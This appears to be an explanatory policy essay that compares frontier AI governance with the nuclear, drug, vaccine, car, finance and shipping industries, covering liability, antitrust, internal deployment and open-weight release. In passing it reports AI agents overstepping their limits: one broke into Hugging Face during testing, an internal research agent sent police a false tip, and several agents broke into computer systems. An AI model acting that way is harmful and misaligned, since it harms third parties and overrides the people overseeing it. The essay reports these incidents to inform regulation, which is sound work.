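Frontier AI has only a small number of developers, which is one of the conditions that helped US nuclear operators regulate themselves. But every US nuclear operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, while several important AI developers, including those in China, are outside the Frontier Model Forum. Even one outside developer that moves quickly can put more careful developers at a competitive disadvantage.

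AI developers bear only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. The summer's incidents led politicians to demand action against the whole industry, and several developers' leaders then called for a slower pace. This suggests the leaders feared the consequences of a rival's mistake, though they may also have worried about the technology itself. But a customer who loses faith in one developer can switch to another within minutes, so a developer can gain from a rival's accident in a way that most nuclear operators couldn't.

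Governments could also find it hard to shut down an industry that millions of businesses use every day. If AI developers expect this, they are more like bankers, who expect governments to keep their industry running, than nuclear operators, who fear that one accident could close theirs.

AI lags furthest behind established industries in sanctions. An evaluator can publish an embarrassing report, but no insurer has to raise the developer's premiums in response, and no association whose membership the developer needs can expel it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give them little weight in their decisions. Criticism may even harm the evaluator instead of the developer. METR notes that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

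Transluce's confidential report to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear institute's pressure on company boards. A similar report helped remove the leaders of the Peach Bottom plant, but only after the regulator had shut the plant. No US regulator has comparable power over an AI model, but the European Commission does, and an evaluator's published findings could give it a reason to act.

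### Could a safety agreement break competition law?

American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Sharing a method for testing models is unlikely to cause legal trouble, because customers lose nothing. An agreement to delay new models would do more to end a race between developers, but it is much riskier legally because it resembles an agreement to restrict supply.

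An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would produce cheap and dangerous designs, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Courts could reject a similar defense from AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety.

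On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of an agreement, because companies can reach the same view without agreeing to act on it. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say to one another. Successful plaintiffs in such cases collect three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 each a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million instead of $120 million.

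Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that developers could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. His position is reasonable for steps each company can take without asking anybody, such as letting in evaluators, publishing incidents or delaying its own model. Seeking a waiver is reasonable for a joint promise to pause, with penalties for cheating.

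Most competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). An exemption could protect companies that used safety talks to divide up the market or keep out a smaller rival. With guidance, officials would explain which agreements they consider acceptable, as the Justice Department already does for companies that submit a specific plan. But such guidance only describes what the government intends to do, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

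Asking for a law is a safer way for developers to seek a common limit on speed. American courts generally let competitors lobby together for rules that would restrict competition, and a limit set by Congress would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

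## Using liability and regulation together

Drug companies, airlines and car makers must satisfy regulators and can also be sued. In September 2026, some opponents of AI regulation argued that the threat of lawsuits would be enough to keep AI developers careful. In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell worked out a general way to judge such claims.

### Four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability, which acts after harm, with regulation, which acts before it. Liability works better if the firm knows more about the risk than the government does, because the firm then chooses its own precautions. Regulation works better if the firm couldn't pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. The choice also depends on what each system costs to run. Applying these tests to three products gives different answers:

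| | Toaster | New drug | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The maker, which favours liability | The maker, but the FDA can reanalyse its trials, so regulation can work | The developer, which favours liability, though its own knowledge is poor |
| Can the firm pay? | Usually, which favours liability | A large company usually can, but a small one may not | For most accidents but not for a catastrophe, which favours regulation |
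| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Rarely, because a fire or shock is easy to trace | Often, because side effects can look like ordinary illness, which favours regulation | Often, if the harm is widely spread or a user helped to cause it, which favours regulation |
| Which system costs less to run? | Liability, because few toasters hurt anyone | Unclear, because trials and mass lawsuits are both expensive | Probably regulation, because there are few developers to inspect |

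Shavell concluded that governments were broadly sensible to leave most everyday accidents to the courts and to directly regulate serious dangers to health and the environment.

For frontier AI, the least clear question is whether developers or regulators know more about the risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will know more than regulators even if the law requires them to share information, because some expertise is hard to pass on. But developers may misjudge the risks, which weakens the case for letting them choose the precautions.

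On ability to pay, Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care.

The cost of enforcing liability depends on how often harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine a firm's conduct only after an accident. Suppose inspecting 10,000 firms costs $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. If 20 of them cause accidents and each lawsuit costs $100,000, the lawsuits cost $2 million in total. This advantage matters little for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to inspect and an accident could cost far more than any inspection.

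### How the two systems combine

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why using both is often best. In the model, a firm spends x on precautions, which reduce the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of precaution minimises total expected cost, x + p(x)h.

But a firm with assets y that faces a lawsuit with probability q minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm usually takes too little care if victims might not sue or if it couldn't pay them in full. A regulator can require precautions directly, but in this model it doesn't know how much harm each firm could cause, so it must set one standard for all firms.

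Suppose an industry has equal numbers of small and large plants. An accident would do $200 million of harm at a small plant and $1 billion at a large one. The yearly chance of an accident is 10% without precautions, 5% with basic precautions that cost $7 million, and 2% with full precautions that cost $17 million. Every firm can pay, but victims sue only half the time.

| | Small plant | Large plant | Yearly cost of precautions and expected harm for one plant of each size |
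|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No precautions | Full precautions | $57 million |
| Regulation alone | Full precautions | Full precautions | $58 million |
| Liability and a basic standard | Basic precautions | Full precautions | $54 million |

A regulator acting alone should require full precautions, because a basic standard would leave the large plants too dangerous. When victims can also sue, the regulator can set a lower standard that suits small plants, and the threat of damages will lead the large plants to exceed it.

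If victims always sued, liability alone would also bring the cost down to $54 million. If they sued less than a third of the time, the large plants would only meet the basic standard. The regulator should then require full precautions from everyone, just as it would if nobody could sue.

Frontier AI probably needs a different balance of liability and regulation for different harms. Policymakers can rely largely on liability for accidents that victims could trace to a developer and that the developer could pay for, but they have to rely mainly on regulation for catastrophes. In an extension of the model, Shavell considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. A standard can then also correct firms that underestimate the danger. An agency that tested AI models from several developers might have such knowledge.

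### Vaccines after 1988

Combining liability and regulation can also waste money. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that liability raises costs without improving safety when a regulator already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce.

Suppose the threat of lawsuits would lead a company to test a drug on 1,000 patients, but the FDA requires 3,000. The company will test it on 3,000 whether or not patients can sue. Lawsuits still raise the drug's price, so some people go without a drug that would have been worth its cost. If the FDA required only 500, ending liability would make the drug cheaper, but the company might also test it on fewer patients.

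Congress created a chance to study how liability and regulation work together when it reduced vaccine makers' liability. Vaccine lawsuits had claimed $3.6 billion in damages between 1980 and 1986, raising fears that manufacturers would leave the market. Since October 1988, people injured by the main childhood vaccines have had to apply to the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a tax on each dose, before suing. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time of vaccination, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. They can reject the program's decision and sue, but not on some grounds, such as failure to warn.

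Philipson and colleagues compared the prices of vaccines that had attracted many lawsuits and vaccines that had attracted few. The best comparison is between the DTP vaccine and a version without the pertussis component, which was the target of the lawsuits. In 1975, the two cost 76 and 74 cents a dose. By 1986, liability seemed to account for nearly 96% of the DTP vaccine's price.

After the programme began, the DTP vaccine's pre-tax price fell by 34%, adjusted for inflation, while the other version became slightly more expensive. The prices of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which had also faced heavy liability, fell by 22% to 31%. Buyers also paid the new tax, initially $4.56 a dose for DTP, but the researchers report similar results when they include it.

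The programme also seems to have compensated people more efficiently. Its average award was about $1 million, compared with about $420,000 for claims in the early 1980s. Lawyers' fees came to about 6 cents per dollar of compensation, excluding the cost of running the programme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites estimates that 85% of the money reaches victims, compared with roughly 50% in ordinary lawsuits.

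The evidence on safety is much weaker. The designs of existing vaccines did not change, so the researchers infer that those vaccines became no more dangerous, though manufacturers could have become less careful in production. For newer vaccines, they used reports of adverse events from 1990 to 2006. Vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children of the recommended age and those introduced after it averaged 9.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

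All these reports came after the programme began, so they can't show whether safety changed when it started. Adverse event reports are also an imperfect measure of safety. The study describes a later pertussis vaccine, DTaP, as safer than DTP, but in its own figures DTaP has about twice as many reports per child. The researchers also counted children of the right age instead of doses.

The study is therefore good evidence that reducing liability made vaccines cheaper, but it doesn't show that safety stayed the same. Philipson and colleagues limit their argument to conduct that the FDA already oversees and accept that lawsuits may help where the agency enforces its rules poorly. No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, so their case for reducing drug companies' liability doesn't extend to AI developers.

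### When a regulation blocks a lawsuit

Pre-emption allows a federal rule to override state law, including a victim's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state lawsuits over the safety of medical devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. Victims can usually still sue the makers of devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled existing ones. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label does not by itself block lawsuits over inadequate warnings.

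Supporters of pre-emption say it keeps 50 states from each regulating the same product. Without it, a company may add so many warnings to avoid lawsuits that patients overlook the important ones. But pre-emption also removes a reason for companies to make products safer than the regulator requires, or to act quickly on dangers that appear after approval. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, a drug the FDA had approved.

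Pre-emption does the least damage when the federal standard is strict and the regulator keeps checking the product. It would do much more damage if Congress blocked state lawsuits but required AI developers only to publish safety plans. A developer could then comply with a weak plan and owe nothing to the people its model harmed.

### When a firm follows the rules

A regulation can also affect a lawsuit without blocking it. In American negligence cases, breaking a safety rule is usually strong evidence that a firm was careless, while following the rule helps the firm but doesn't guarantee a win. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how this can make both liability and regulation more effective.

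Suppose a required safeguard costs a developer $5 million and the fine for leaving it out is $1 million. The developer would save money by paying the fine. If leaving it out also carries a 5% chance of $200 million in damages, the expected cost of leaving it out rises by $10 million to $11 million, and the developer will install the safeguard.

Some laws make compliance with a regulatory standard a complete defence against liability. This gives firms a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it. If a further precaution would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm, a fully protected developer would save nothing in damages by taking it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such a defence could freeze AI safety practices while people still know little about what works. The defence would make more sense if regulators had a demanding standard and updated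 it often.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts may use the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of reasonable care. A company that has publicly promised to follow the framework would find it harder to argue that the framework's precautions are unreasonable. This could lead developers to promise less, as could California's fines for breaking a safety plan.

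### Could lawsuits replace AI regulation?

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, arguing that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the EU's approach in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* and urged lawmakers to take liability seriously.

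There is a good case for liability. Courts can consider a new kind of harm without waiting for a regulator to foresee it, and many judges in different states are harder to lobby than one agency. Victims can also sue even if officials would rather not.

In a Wall Street Journal column, *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) argues that liability pushes companies to be safe much more effectively than regulation does. BMW and Mercedes had German approval for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but both paused the technology in 2026. The companies blamed costs. Kessler thinks they feared that courts would hold them responsible for crashes, whereas the driver would probably be at fault in a car that required constant attention.

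If Kessler is right, liability made the companies more cautious than their regulator required. But they may also have protected themselves by leaving responsibility with drivers, which doesn't necessarily make the cars safer. An AI developer could similarly make users approve every step an agent takes, then blame them for missing a mistake.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argues that the case for liability is not a reason to reject regulation. He agrees with the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but points out that aviation needs both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also combine liability with government standards, checks and incident investigations.

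Marcus told Hawley in 2023 that lawsuits could take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. Even a ruling that took five years would concern a model that its developer had probably replaced long before. The businessman Mark Cuban told Sacks that relying on liability assumes somebody can write new laws for AI or work out how to apply the old ones. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation, according to Marcus.

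Others want to limit state liability rules as well. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supports a federal moratorium partly because different state rules could burden small developers and judges may lack the expertise to apply them consistently. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) replies that Frazier underestimates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Anyone who wants courts to replace regulators would have to oppose such a moratorium, since it could leave developers facing little liability or regulation.

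### Tort law in a supporting part

van der Merwe and colleagues, two of whom work with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, would choose regulation if they had to choose. They think tort law, the body of law under which people sue for harm, should support it.

One of their reasons is that liability lets each developer act on its own view of the risk. Suppose five developers build equally dangerous models with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and estimate that chance at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The developer with the 0.5% estimate expects to pay the least in damages, so it will be the most eager to release its model. The most overconfident company then determines how quickly models are released. Regulation can require the same precautions from all five, whatever they believe.

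Regulation can also help where fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and recording them. A law can require developers to test for dangers and record the results, or require courts to treat careful testing as evidence of reasonable care.

Tort law can in turn help regulators who can't check everything, because a developer that hides a violation still risks paying for any harm it causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see liability as a stopgap while the United States has no strong rules for frontier AI. They wrote in 2024, before California passed SB 53, but that law still leaves each developer to choose its own safety standards. Until a regulator sets standards, American courts will have to decide case by case what reasonable care means.

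## Speed, harm before sale, open models and competition between countries

Courts, insurers and regulators need time to learn how a product fails, and AI developers give them less time than car makers or drug companies do. AI systems can also do damage before anyone buys them, and in countries where nobody has agreed to the risk. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, it can't take the model back. Older industries have faced similar problems, though some of the comparisons are loose.

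### Slow rules and fast models

In 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, to write 22 new rules. By April 2022 it had finished six, according to GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors. The agency had spent more than ten years on a rule about child seats in side impacts, partly because it had to develop a new crash test and a new dummy.

NHTSA also has to investigate a fault before it can try to force a recall. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) describes a sample of investigations whose preliminary stage averaged 617 days, against a target of 120. The engineering analysis lasted another 1,001 days. New medicines also usually spend several years in human trials, and the FDA then aims to decide on an ordinary application within about a year.

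AI models improve much faster than this. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year and about 50-fold in 617 days. If an AI regulator like NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation when models could do one-hour tasks, models would be able to do tasks that take a person more than a working week by the time the investigation finished.

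The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an analysis of METR's data with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work is less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's figures with data from inside OpenAI. For tasks that a model must complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long. A constant gap of that size equals five doublings, which would give regulators only about 18 extra months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would give them longer.

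Slow rule-making is partly a political choice. GAO found that NHTSA finished a rule on seat belts in coaches in about four years because the agency treated it as a priority. Of the 47 rules the agency began writing between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, it classed 42 as deregulatory. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Governments can act much faster when they want to. Kahn reports that in October 2026, within days of Anthropic's news about the false police tip, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose every known similar incident immediately.

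Finance and cybersecurity also change quickly, and AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends them as better models for AI than nuclear power, whose technology changes slowly. Banks, for example, make one person responsible for each type of risk and have these people meet regularly to discuss new threats.

Financial regulators have also written rules that last. Under a 2010 rule, American stockbrokers must put automatic limits on orders before they reach the market, whatever trading software they use. In 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital still lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, but the regulator could fine the company for inadequate limits without first writing a rule about its software. A similar AI rule might require every developer to be able to cut an agent off from the internet within a minute, however capable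 the agent is.

Finance is only a partly reassuring example, because before the 2008 crisis banks built up enormous risks in securities that regulators poorly understood. But rules that arrive late can still be useful. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race to stay ahead rather than to reach a finishing line. If so, a rule that comes too late for one model can still apply to its successors, provided the first model hasn't done irreparable harm.

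### Harm before sale

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, and the agent that sent police a false tip was an internal research system. Rules that apply only when a company sells a product would not have covered either.

AI systems used only inside a company can be riskier than the products based on them. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions edit the company's code or start training other models. Developers can keep changing these systems, so there is no release date on which a regulator would naturally check them. Nobody outside the company uses them, so no customer or journalist will notice a fault.

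Some laws cover internal use, but not clearly. Kwon and Casper point out that the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on undefined words such as "extensively". The EU AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for itself, but it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would penalise a developer only after it released a system to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), however, examined over 20 legal texts and found that courts could read the word "deploy" in most of them to include internal use, though developers won't know whether courts agree until somebody sues.

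Several older industries face regulation long before they sell anything. A drug company must show the FDA its plans before it tests a new drug on people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and licenses university research reactors, which sell no electricity. American laboratories that keep anthrax or certain other dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections even if they never make a product. In each case the law regulates a dangerous activity, which for AI might be training a very capable model or giving an experimental agent access to the internet.

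Pathogens are easier to regulate in this way because officials can list them. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after it is trained, and developers run far more experiments than a government could approve one by one. If a developer ran 1,000 experiments a month and each took an official one day to review, the government would need about 50 officials for that company alone. Licensing the whole site would take much less work, because officials could approve the developer's precautions once and then inspect them, as they do with laboratories.

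### Releases that nobody can reverse

When a manufacturer recalls a car, it can trace most owners and repair their cars. The Takata airbag recall eventually covered tens of millions of vehicles. Recalls always miss some cars, but an unrepaired car mainly endangers the people in or near it.

A published AI model is different because anyone who has a copy can make more. People download gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If OpenAI found a serious danger in it and persuaded 99% of users to delete their copies, the rest could still share theirs. Users can also retrain open models to remove their safeguards, and have already done this to thousands of them.

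Scientific publishing is a closer comparison than recalls. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board accepted revised versions the next year. Whether or not it was right, its advice could matter only because the journals had not yet published the papers.

Most proposals for open models therefore concentrate on the decision to publish. The most detailed comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They sort models into three zones:

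- In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

To choose a zone, the developer must consider the worst a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model do. Tse and colleagues therefore think open models should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones. They cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving such knowledge out of the training data works better, although a user can still supply it later.

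Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. This gave Z.AI several chances to stop the release. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that makes open models has an obvious interest in concluding that it can publish them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another test, "marginal risk", which measures how much danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This avoids blocking a model that does nothing new. But the report warns that small additions can accumulate. Suppose five releases in a row each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one, all five may look acceptable, although together they add one percentage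 point.

Others want firmer limits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep the weights of the most capable systems private and leave less capable models open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie release to concrete safety tests and withhold any model that can't be released safely. Such limits would reduce the benefits of open models, which let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers and let outside researchers study how models work. An American licensing law might also face a free speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and would build protections for speech into any licensing system.

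### Flags of convenience

A country that sets strict rules may drive companies to one that doesn't. Shipping is the standard example. A ship must obey the safety laws of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries sell their flags to foreign owners without checking that the ships meet international standards. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) found that these "flags of convenience" covered 19.6% of the world's container ship tonnage in 1980 and 82.3% in 2019. Owners were more likely to adopt them when freight rates were low, which suggests they did so to cut costs.

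Owners also protect themselves from lawsuits. By 2020, about 90% of registered shipowners were subsidiaries with only one ship each. If a tanker sinks and pollutes a coast, its legal owner may have nothing left to pay the victims.

Countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining the worst ones. Canada and 26 European countries share their results under an agreement called the Paris MoU. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) examined 183,819 inspections in several parts of the world and found a measurable effect on very serious accidents, but not on lesser ones. Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. The shipping news service TradeWinds reports that more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no inspection that year. Vuillemey found that in the three months after a ship was detained, owners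 were more likely to move it to a new subsidiary to limit their liability.

### Why car makers met foreign standards

Strict rules can also spread from one country to others. In the 1970s the United States, and California in particular, set much tighter limits on car exhaust than most other countries. Foreign manufacturers built cleaner cars so they could keep selling there. German companies that already fitted catalytic converters for American buyers later supported similar rules in Europe, where some of their rivals were less prepared. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect".

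A strict market has this influence when companies can't afford to lose it, officials can check the product, and making one version for everyone costs less than making two. Suppose a car maker could fit clean engines to all its cars for $300 million, or run a separate production line for the strict market for $500 million. It would choose the first option, so even cars sold where the law doesn't require clean engines would have them.

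AI fits this pattern only in part. If the European Union demands a thorough test before release, the developer has to do it only once, and customers everywhere benefit. But if the EU objects to a particular feature, the developer may switch it off for European users, which is much cheaper than running a second production line. Restricting market access also doesn't protect a country from an agent that attacks its computers from a test abroad, or from an open model that its residents download, because border controls can't stop either of them.

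### The American and Chinese positions

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to government testing of the most capable models before release. The testing is formally voluntary, but industry executives think avoiding it would be risky. The framework for the testing exempts open models made by American companies, according to the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The government therefore does the least to check the American models that can't be withdrawn once released. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, so it was unclear which models were covered.

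Competition with China makes it harder to restrict American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says that Chinese laboratories have become the global default for open models, and argues for a legal safe harbour for American ones. The United States had not banned Chinese models by October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes US policy as a mix of limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American alternatives.

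China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, but the rules don't cover systems that a company never offers to the public. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If the standards cover testing and internal use, they could go further than American law. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI that month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An agreement would need some way for each country to check the other's developers, as port inspectors check foreign ships.

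### Learning from accidents

Older industries became safer largely by learning from disasters. Congress created America's road safety agencies after road deaths rose in the 1950s and 1960s. Stricter drug laws and the nuclear operators' institute also followed disasters or near-disasters. This works only if society can recover from each accident and change the product before the next. If the first serious AI accident were an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, it would be too late to apply the lesson. Askell and colleagues therefore say that responsible development generally requires a very low risk of irreversible catastrophe from the start.

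Sceptics reply that smaller accidents will come first, because models will be able to do limited damage before they can do enormous damage. This is plausible, but the risk depends on how many small accidents people need before they act. If 1 serious AI failure in 100 is irreversible and governments need ten failures to write good rules, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of those ten is irreversible. If the share is 1 in 20, the chance is 40%. The share may also rise as models become more capable, so a run of minor incidents would not prove that the next one will be minor.

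The incidents of 2026 partly support the sceptics. Agents broke into computer systems and did limited damage, and developers, courts and governments responded. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the hacking incidents were failures of ordinary security, and that calling models "rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. If they are right, developers can prevent many such incidents with precautions they already understand.

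Some executives at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to expect something worse. Kahn cites an Axios report that they have privately planned for the public reaction to a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. A country could recover from most attacks like that, and lawmakers would probably act afterwards. But they might learn little from a cyberattack about how to stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon.

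Developers also have to notice small accidents to learn from them. Anthropic found its agent's false tip to the police only when it searched old logs. Even noticing may not be enough, since OpenAI had to pause training over its agents' behaviour again two months after the Hugging Face attack.
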